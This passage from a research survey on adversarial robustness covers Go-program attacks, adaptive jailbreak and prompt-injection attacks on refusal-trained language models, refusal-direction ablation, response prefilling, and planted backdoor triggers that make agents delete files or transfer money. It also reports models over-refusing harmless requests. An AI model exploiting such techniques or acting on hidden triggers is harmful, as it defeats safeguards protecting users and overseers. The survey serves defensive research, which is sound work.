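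The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its parameters. It soon learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

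Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

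This attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But it was a poor player and lost to amateurs. An amateur can also easily defend against the trick by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

None of the new attacker's wins against the patched program came from early passing. The rule had made such wins impossible, because the program could calculate exactly when a pass was safe and block unsafe passes regardless of the network's output. KataGo's developer tried to deal with the rings through training instead of a rule.

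### Three defences against the ring attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023 the known attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and it won 47% of games at a superhuman level of search. They noted that each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against the undefended program, and thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack require too much computing to be practical.

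*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table below gives the results. More search usually helps the defender, so a win rate means little without the amount of search. The last column compares the attacker's training with the defender's, counting the training of any earlier attacker that the researchers built on.

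| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice from more attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program and attacker, more search | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
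| Same program and attacker, more search | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same program, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker in the first row, which used no ring, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. The developer added positions from this attack and from the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the newer ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games. They started from an older attacker, and the extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or about 0.7% of the computing that had gone into the defender.

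For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, which was meant to preserve its ordinary skill. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when given a moderate amount of search, but rarely reached 100%. Every new attacker found another version of the ring. The versions looked only slightly different to a human player and were equally easy for one to stop. The training also appears to have weakened the defender's ordinary play, because the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

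The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network uses convolution, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that instead used a transformer, which can compare any two points on the board directly. The original ring attacker won only 2.5% of games against this program, but after further training against it, the attacker won 78%. This attack took a relatively large amount of computing. The extra training alone used roughly 70% as much as the defender's training, partly because the defender had been trained so little.

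A later defence looks better, but its test was easier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the convolutional and transformer designs in one network. In 720 games from 24 positions that already contained rings, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. Both networks had learned from the same human games, so the mixed design seems to help with rings. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. The transformer program had also done well against the original attacker until that attacker trained against it.

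### Attack cost as a measure of safety

These experiments use the effort needed to find a failure as a measure of robustness. Tseng and colleagues give it an exact definition for Go. In slightly simplified form, the cost of beating a program $\pi$ in at least a share $q$ of games is

$$C_q(\pi)=\min_{a}\ \{\text{computing used to train } a \;:\; a \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } q \text{ of games}\}$$

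where $a$ ranges over all attackers that use no more computing per move than $\pi$. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments give only an upper bound. If an attacker succeeds after 1,400 GPU-days of training, the true cost is at most 1,400 GPU-days. If it fails, a better method might still succeed for much less.

An attack can fail even when the defender is vulnerable, as happened with the nine-round defender. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the defender used 4,096. But the last attacker from the nine rounds beat the same defender in 59% of games at 4,096 steps. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight had also done badly against the defenders they trained on, and the ninth attacker later beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that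 the earlier attackers had probably got stuck, and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the final one.

The time needed to find a failure is more useful for comparing two systems under the same attack. Each day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to a classifier without telling them which one, so the doubling of this time is good evidence that those contractors, with that tool, found the final version harder to fool. In an eight-hour day, one of them would find about 18 failures instead of 37. This may discourage an attacker with little time, but an attacker who can hire a second person could find about as many failures as before.

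Finding an attack can also take much more work than reusing it. The original search for the ring trick took 2,223 GPU-days, but a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the trick from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used it against several other programs.

Tseng and colleagues still think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, since defending against any known attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so they recommend work on faster ways to find varied attacks. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it. All their attackers trained against a frozen copy of the defender, which is realistic for a program that anyone can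 download but less so for an online service whose operator can watch for repeated attempts and respond.

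## Attack tests on language models trained to refuse

In the Go experiments, each new attacker could train against the program it had to beat. Language models have usually faced easier, static tests, in which researchers collect jailbreaks that worked on earlier models and count how many still work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero. With the adapted attacks, they rose above 90% for most of the 12.

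### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team used four kinds of attack. Three were automated and shared one loop, in which a program proposes texts, scores the defended system's responses, keeps the best texts and builds new ones from them. The first used gradients, the second trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and the third used evolutionary search. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the attack it expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

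Three of the defences are learned interlocks. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions apart from data and to ignore any instruction that appears in the data. Meta SecAlign has the same aim, and trains the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the injected one. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks by training the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Against Circuit Breakers, the trained attacker succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. In every case tested against StruQ, it made the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Most of the successful texts were written to look like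 messages from the system's operator.

Separate detectors did little better. These are small classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. As with Redwood's story filter, the block is enforced once the classifier flags something, but the classifier has to learn what to flag. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. It had access to each detector's confidence score, which real attackers often lack. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

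Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. With a full description, the search found texts that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it compares a large group's combined results with one program's. Still, the participants broke every case that the program could not, so a failed automated attack is poor evidence of safety.

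The study gave its attackers ample computing power and deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. Its results therefore show that failures remain, but not whether the defences made them harder to find. A defence that made attacks take ten times as much work could produce the same 96%. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That is a reasonable standard for a bank or a weapons laboratory. A developer who mainly wants to discourage casual misuse might settle for less, but would then need to know how much work an attack takes, which this study does not measure.

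### Stored attacks and attacks searched for during training

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of the three trained defences on how their developers used attacks in training. A developer can prepare a fixed set of attacks in advance and train the model on it. Because the set stays the same as the model changes, the model can reach a low loss by learning to recognise whatever those attacks have in common. Alternatively, the training program can search for a new attack on the current model at every step, which carries out the inner maximisation in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. If the model learns to recognise only the features of one attack, the next search can find a version without them.

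According to Nasr and colleagues, only searching for attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness in image recognition, and only within the space of attacks that the search explored. The coverage argument explains this limit. If the search for attacks on the server agent varies only the wording of the warning, the training does not directly teach the agent to resist a forged operator message, although some resistance may carry over.

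*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) illustrates the restriction in language models. The paper compares a new defence with several older ones, including a method that searches at each training step for small changes to the model's numerical representation of a prompt. Before that training, an attack that adds a string of odd-looking tokens worked better on four of five open models than an attack in which another language model rewrites the request as plausible prose. Afterwards, the rewriting attack worked better on all five. On Llama2-7B, the added string's success rate fell from 58% to 19.5%, while the rewriting attack's rose from 11% to 31%. On each of the other four models, both rates fell, but the rewriting attack's fell by a smaller proportion. A small numerical change probably resembles an added string more than it resembles a thoroughly reworded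 request.

### Safety training covers less ground than capability training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why so many kinds of attack work. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its abilities, so the model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The second is competing objectives. Developers also train a model to follow instructions and to continue text naturally, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against both.

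They tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models, with 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. To test competing objectives, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a phrase that would make a refusal unnatural. It complied with seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when told to begin with a plain greeting. When given rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, it complied with eight requests (25%), compared with none when given the opposite rules. The greeting comparison is weak evidence by itself, but in both comparisons GPT-4 complied more often when its instructions discouraged refusal.

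The test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a standard code that represents any data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when both request and answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it could not read the code. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it vulnerable to an attack that mostly failed on the weaker model.

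Claude v1.3 shows that training against a known attack can largely stop that attack without making the model safe from a person who can choose among attacks. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Of four role-play jailbreaks popular at the time, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on at least half of the requests. However, Claude also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play wording, which suggests that it had learned to reject the wording more than the harm. For every one of the 32 requests tested, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

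Wei and colleagues could not see how either company had trained its model, so they had to infer the causes. They predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives is part of the training and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. Simple codes worked poorly in at least one recent test. Coalson and Hong tried Base64 and two other disguises on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and got harmful answers only 1.3% of the time on average. This may mean that safety training now covers such codes, or that models of this size read them as poorly as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

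### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

Another explanation looks at where in an answer the safety training acts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared open models before and after their developers had trained them to chat and refuse. They took harmful requests $x$ with ready-made harmful answers $y$, and at each position $k$ in the answer they calculated

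$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

$y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and each $\pi$ gives one model's probabilities for the next token. The quantity is zero where the two models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions differ more. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would have.

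Two experiments by Qi and colleagues confirmed that whether a model gives a harmful answer depends heavily on how the answer begins. In the first, they inserted the opening of a harmful answer and let safety-trained models continue. As the opening grew longer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. In the second, they made models without safety training start their answers with an apology and a refusal. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% of 330 requests to 2.1%, and Gemma-7B's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely moves from refusal to compliance, so a model that has learned only to begin with a refusal looks safe.

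Training methods allow this shortcut, though developers do not choose it. People who write model answers for training would find it strange to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. Training by reward scores answers that the model produces itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. Training therefore barely covers the part of the input space that consists of half-finished harmful answers. This also explains why attacks that prescribe an opening succeed, which Wei and colleagues had attributed to competing objectives. Qi and colleagues also showed that a little further fine-tuning can remove refusal from an open-weight model.

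Their remedy was to train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and this often improved robustness. Coalson and Hong later tested this kind of training against six jailbreak methods. The average success rate was between 2.2% and 9.0% on four models but 39.6% on Gemma2-9B. On that model, an attack that reverses the word order succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a further improvement from training in stages. Compared with a standard method, it lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much over the whole answer, and it also made inserted openings less effective.

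A model may also continue to detect harm while it writes a harmful answer, in which case, in the terms used for the server agent, it has overridden a warning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model's internal activity at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, more clearly as the answer grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens.

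### Refusal runs largely through one internal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside the network. At each point in a text, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged this activity over harmful instructions and over harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in that space. If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length one, then

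$$x' = x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

is the activity $x$ with its component along that direction removed and everything else unchanged.

In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing the component along this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they previously refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the models' parameters to make the removal permanent had the same effect. Three edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of HarmBench requests. The largest edited Llama-2 model did so for 62.9% of requests without its standard instructions, which include explicit safety rules, but for only 4.4% with them. Some models can evidently still refuse without this direction in certain circumstances.

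An outsider who can only send prompts cannot edit a model's internal activity, so the finding does not by itself explain jailbreaks. Coalson and Hong provide part of the explanation. They measured activity along the refusal direction under six jailbreak methods, and all six reduced it, by up to 83%. They also ran a causal test on the Gemma2-9B model that had resisted the word-reversal attack poorly. The attack cut activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored this activity while the model wrote its answer, the attack's success rate fell to zero, while a random change of the same size left it at 80%. This is good evidence that the attack worked by suppressing the direction, though the test covered only one attack on one model.

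Later studies have found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The extra directions do not serve as backups when the single averaged direction is removed. Coalson and Hong removed it from four open models that had given harmful answers to at most 2.5% of plain requests, and the rate rose to between 60% and 92%.

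These explanations are compatible, and each describes a simple way for training to succeed. The training loss would hardly fall further if the model also refused requests written in unfamiliar codes, could still refuse halfway through an answer, or had a second route to refusal inside the network. Ordinary training therefore does little to produce these abilities unless the developer adds cases that require them.

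### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong tried to train a model to refuse in several different ways. In each round of training, they search for a direction in the model's internal activity whose removal stops it from refusing. They then block that direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests with the block in place, so it has to learn another way to refuse. On harmless requests, they leave these directions unblocked and penalise any departure from the original model's answers. In effect, this is adversarial training in which the attacker interferes with the model's internal activity instead of choosing its input.

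After ten rounds, six jailbreak methods succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against five open models. Against models trained by four older methods, they succeeded between 2.1% and 11.1% of the time on average. The difference from the closest older method, latent adversarial training, could be due to chance. The new models answered an average of 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for models given latent adversarial training. However, on one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share Gemma2-9B answered still fell from 100% to 76%.

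Measurements inside Llama3-8B support the claim of redundancy. With all ten directions removed at once, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round blocked only the latest direction, and removing that version's ten directions raised the rate to 97%. The six jailbreak methods weakened the first five directions in the new model by 10% to 58%, but never shut off all five. The other five showed almost no activity on any prompt, so the model has fewer working mechanisms than training rounds. A new search of the finished model also found a direction whose removal raised the rate to 17%, so the backups work less well against the loss of a direction that training did not block.

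The test was only partly adaptive. Three of the six methods optimised their prompts against each defended model, while the other three used fixed templates or rewrote each request without reference to the model. All six were existing methods, used with standard settings or in a standard form. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run general-purpose attacks without fitting them to the defence. An attacker who knew about the redundancy might search for prompts that suppress several directions together. Until someone tries this, the 1.6% measures resistance only to familiar attacks.

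In the additional tests, the word-reversal attack still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B. Trying up to 7,200 random variations of each request succeeded for 14% of requests on Llama2-7B and 12% on Gemma2-2B, down from 98% and 82%. Llama3-8B had the best score of all against the six jailbreak methods, at 0.5%, but when Coalson and Hong inserted the opening of a compliant answer, it continued harmfully in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Anyone who runs an open model can insert such an opening, though a user who can only send prompts may be unable to.

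The method's name somewhat overstates what it does. Coalson and Hong have added redundancy, but the model, unlike a railway semaphore, still has no safe default state. It answers the request once an attacker has suppressed every refusal mechanism.

### Activation consistency training

Another method has faced an attacker that learned. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They start from pairs of prompts. In each pair, $p$ is a plain prompt and $p'$ is the same prompt in disguise or with an injection added. Training minimises

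$$\mathbb{E}_{(p,\,p')}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\theta}(p')_{\ell,t}-h_{0}(p)_{\ell,t}\big\|^{2}$$

where $h_0$ is the internal activity of the original model, $h_\theta$ is that of the model in training, and $\ell$ runs over the layers of the network. The positions $t$ are the tokens that both prompts have in common at the very end, typically about six, just before the model starts to reason. The training thus teaches the model to enter the same internal state for a disguised request as for the plain one, which it already refuses. For a prompt injection, the target is the state it would be in if the injected text were not there.

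Shah and colleagues trained a language model separately against each defended model, rewarding it for successful attacks. The table gives its success rates on five models. An attack counted as successful if any of 40 attempts worked for a harmful request, or any of eight for a prompt injection.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Injections, before | Injections, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
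| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 33% | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak results are the best that any of these trained defences has achieved against an attack fitted to it. They also complicate Nasr and colleagues' conclusion about stored attacks, because Shah and colleagues used a fixed set of only about 100 jailbreak pairs for each model. How a method uses its examples also seems to matter. Shah and colleagues trained other copies on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's answers instead of its internal state. On Qwen3-8B, the learning attacker succeeded on 30% of requests against the version trained on answers and on none against the version trained on internal state.

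The prompt-injection results are much weaker, and they again show how little a static test reveals. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the defended Qwen3-8B in 0.7% of attempts, while the learning attacker succeeded on 59% of examples. These figures aren't directly comparable because the attacker had eight tries at each example. But eight independent tries at 0.7% would succeed only about 5% of the time, so most of the difference comes from the attacker's ability to learn. On Gemma, the defence did almost nothing to stop the learning attacker, whose success rate was 96% (one of the paper's tables gives 100%).

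The attack was adaptive but limited in strength. The jailbreak attacker practised on 15 harmful requests with about 1,800 attempts, whereas the injection attacker had about 19,200, so some of the difference between the two sets of results may be due to practice rather than the defence. Success on the undefended models shows that the attackers were competent, but it does not show that they came close to the best possible attack on the defended ones. Several Go attackers had stalled against programs that a later attacker beat. Shah and colleagues did not use gradients from inside the defended models, and no human attackers took part. The jailbreak training also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

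The method appears to make refusal less dependent on how an answer begins. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. The defended models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained to reproduce answers followed the inserted reasoning. In another test, the defended Qwen3-8B refused all 82 requests even when the first sentence of a compliant answer had been written for it.

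However, the defence still seems to depend heavily on one direction in each layer's internal activity. Shah and colleagues found this direction by averaging the change that the training had made to that activity just before the answer. Subtracting it from the defended model's activity largely undid the defence on the two Qwen models, and adding it to the undefended model's activity made that model refuse jailbreaks. On the other three models the effect was partial. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this directly, but jailbreak prompts had suppressed the refusal direction in earlier models, and a stronger attacker might find prompts that suppress this one. The tests also placed every injection in a single piece of text, so they do not show how well the method would protect an agent that, like the server agent, reads one tool result after another and acts on each.

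## Experiments with planted triggers

According to the coverage argument, a failure can survive any amount of training that never sets it off. This is hard to test on a real model, because developers cannot check for failures they do not know about. Researchers therefore plant a failure themselves. One team trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. A second team, which does not know the trigger, tries to train the misbehaviour away. The first team then supplies the trigger and counts how often the model still misbehaves.

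*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer. Normally the model gives the correct capital whatever the user suggests. After training on poisoned examples, it agrees with any suggestion if a certain short phrase comes before the question. A working trigger of this kind succeeds on nearly 100% of prompts that contain it. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a tester who never types the phrase sees nothing unusual.

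### A replication with Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates a 2024 study which found that standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove harmful behaviour that researchers had tied to a trigger. Several other researchers had since failed to plant triggers that survived ordinary fine-tuning, so the replication copied the original set-up as closely as possible, using Meta's open models Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

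They trained each model to answer normally unless the prompt began with a particular tag, and then to repeat a hostile sentence dozens of times. Before the attempts to remove this behavior, all five variants showed it on every triggered prompt. The variants differed in size, in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters), and in the source of the normal answers used for training. For the "distilled" variants, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each answer, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training. Four variants learned from more than 100 million tokens of output, and the undistilled 8B variant from 37 million.

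The team then tried to remove the behaviour in two ways. One was ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers written by another model, Qwen. The other was fine-tuning on answers Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate to the same kind of prompts. The team did not count a removal as successful if it badly damaged the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

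| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Planted behaviour after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Planted behaviour after pirate-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

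The undistilled 8B variant kept the behaviour even when the team retrained all its parameters instead of a small added set. Pirate-style training with larger steps lowered the behaviour's rate to around 50% but also cut the mathematics score by more than 20%.

Some of these results contradict the 2024 study. According to the replication, that study found that distillation made the behaviour harder to remove, but here the undistilled variants retained it better at both sizes. The 8B models also seemed more resistant than the 70B ones, the opposite of what the earlier study might lead a reader to expect. The replication describes this size difference as weak evidence, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite and the 2024 study compared sizes only for training by reward. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from three models in which other people had planted triggers,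 with little loss of ability.

The replication used Llama models that already had safety training, whereas the original 2024 study used Claude models without it. The replication also could not determine which optimizer the original study had used. It does not claim that the original study was wrong, but it predicts that pirate-style training would have removed the behaviour from that study's models. It did not test adversarial training or training by reward, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding about those methods.

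The results show that training has unpredictable effects on inputs it never covers. The three 70B variants behave alike on ordinary prompts, but safety fine-tuning mostly worked on one and failed on the other two. A company that downloaded one of them would probably not know which optimizer its trainer had used, and testing the model without the trigger would not reveal whether the fine-tuning had worked.

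### Suppression and removal

Even where pirate-style training brought the attack success rate down to zero, it apparently only suppressed the behaviour. When the team trained the models to speak normally again, the hostile sentence came back on triggered prompts, although nobody had given the models new examples of it. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the planted response. If the training had fully removed the behaviour, the models would have had to learn it again. An attack success rate of zero is consistent with either removal or suppression.

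Sometimes the behaviour also disappeared or became much rarer early in the second team's training, then returned as the same training continued. The team plotted eight runs in which this happened. A jump in the training loss accompanied some of the returns but not all, and the team could not predict or prevent them. A developer who tested the model before the behaviour returned would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

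Removing the planted behaviour also made the models less capable. The paper calls the loss fairly substantial but predicts that further training would restore most of it without bringing the behaviour back. There is some reason to doubt this. Instruction following suffered most, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a phrase exactly. Repairing that would probably require teaching the model to speak normally, which is what brought the behaviour back.

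Attempts to remove planted triggers from agents have had similarly uneven results. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), fine-tuning a compromised agent on clean data at first improved its performance on tasks without removing the planted behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a less direct defence. They trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to perform actions such as deleting files or transferring money when it encountered a trigger, which could be a place name, a range of network addresses or a language. The defender does not know this trigger, so it plants a second one and then trains the agent to stop responding to it, hoping that this will also remove the original.

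Planting the second trigger alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In the other cases, the original behaviour survived in whole or in part, or its trigger now set off the defender's planted behaviour. Training away the second trigger then suppressed most of the surviving behaviours. The original's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender taught the agent to ignore the second trigger and finish the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender taught it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action. An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several behaviours together, because planting the second trigger then erased only about 36% of them.

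These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but they may partly reflect suppression too. In one agent that Huang and colleagues examined after the procedure, the original trigger no longer caused the money transfer, but words associated with it still appeared in the intermediate layers. Such traces may be harmless, but they show that an agent can still register a trigger after it stops acting on it, much as the server agent could register a warning without obeying it.

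### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training cannot use a trigger that the search fails to find. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by attacking the model's internal activity instead of its input. If $f_\theta$ stands for the early layers of the network and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

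This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the change $\delta_i$ applied halfway through the network and its size limited by $\epsilon$. A trigger affects the output only through the internal activity it produces. If the attacker can reach similar activity from an ordinary prompt, the developer can train the model to respond well in that state without seeing the trigger.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that failures should be easier to reach by altering a network's internal activity, because that activity represents concepts more compactly than raw text or pixels do. No real input produces some of these altered states, so part of the training may go into failures that could never happen. The search may also miss real failures, because the limit $\epsilon$ keeps it close to the activity of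 ordinary prompts. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether its activity lies within that limit.

To test the method, they planted eight triggers in each of several models and then trained the models on clean data, comparing latent attacks with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the internal activity. In an image classifier, half the triggers were small patches pasted onto the picture. Latent attacks improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to these patches by 68% more than adversarial training did. The advantage was only 1.5% for the other triggers, which were features that occur naturally in photographs, and 1.0% in a classifier trained on Redwood's injury data.

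On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent attacks removed the planted responses more effectively than ordinary adversarial training with one set of training conversations, but less effectively with another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, each of the three kinds of training strengthened the planted response. These experiments test adversarial training more directly than the Llama replication does, although for text they altered the numerical representation of the words, not the words themselves.

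Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific goal. Instead of pushing the model away from the right answer in any direction, it looks for the change that makes a particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

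The developer then trains the model to give the good answer despite this change. The team tested this method on five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The team compared it with ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

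On one model, answers to prompts with the keyword scored −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. On another, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. The second model scored 3.9 without the keyword, so the keyword still made a large difference after the best treatment. Adding latent attacks reduced general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

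In a further test, Sheshadri and colleagues supplied approximate versions of the keywords, which a team in an earlier competition had reconstructed. This resembles adversarial training in which the search comes close to the trigger but does not find it exactly. With preference training alone, the approximate keywords raised the scores of two models, from −8.7 to −4.2 and from −1.3 to 0.6, and made little difference to the other three. Training on an approximate trigger evidently does not reliably protect against the real one.

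The paper seems to go too far in presenting its results as evidence that latent attacks solve the problem raised by the 2024 study. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method requires developers to have a rough idea of the bad response. That requirement is easier to meet for a learned interlock than for hidden misbehaviour in general. For example, the developer of the server agent knows that the forbidden response is another delete command after a warning, even without knowing what might cause it.

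The method also needs careful adjustment. Casper and colleagues found it sensitive to which layer they attacked, and chose the layer by comparing ordinary performance and robustness. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure robustness to it, and so has less information for choosing the layer.

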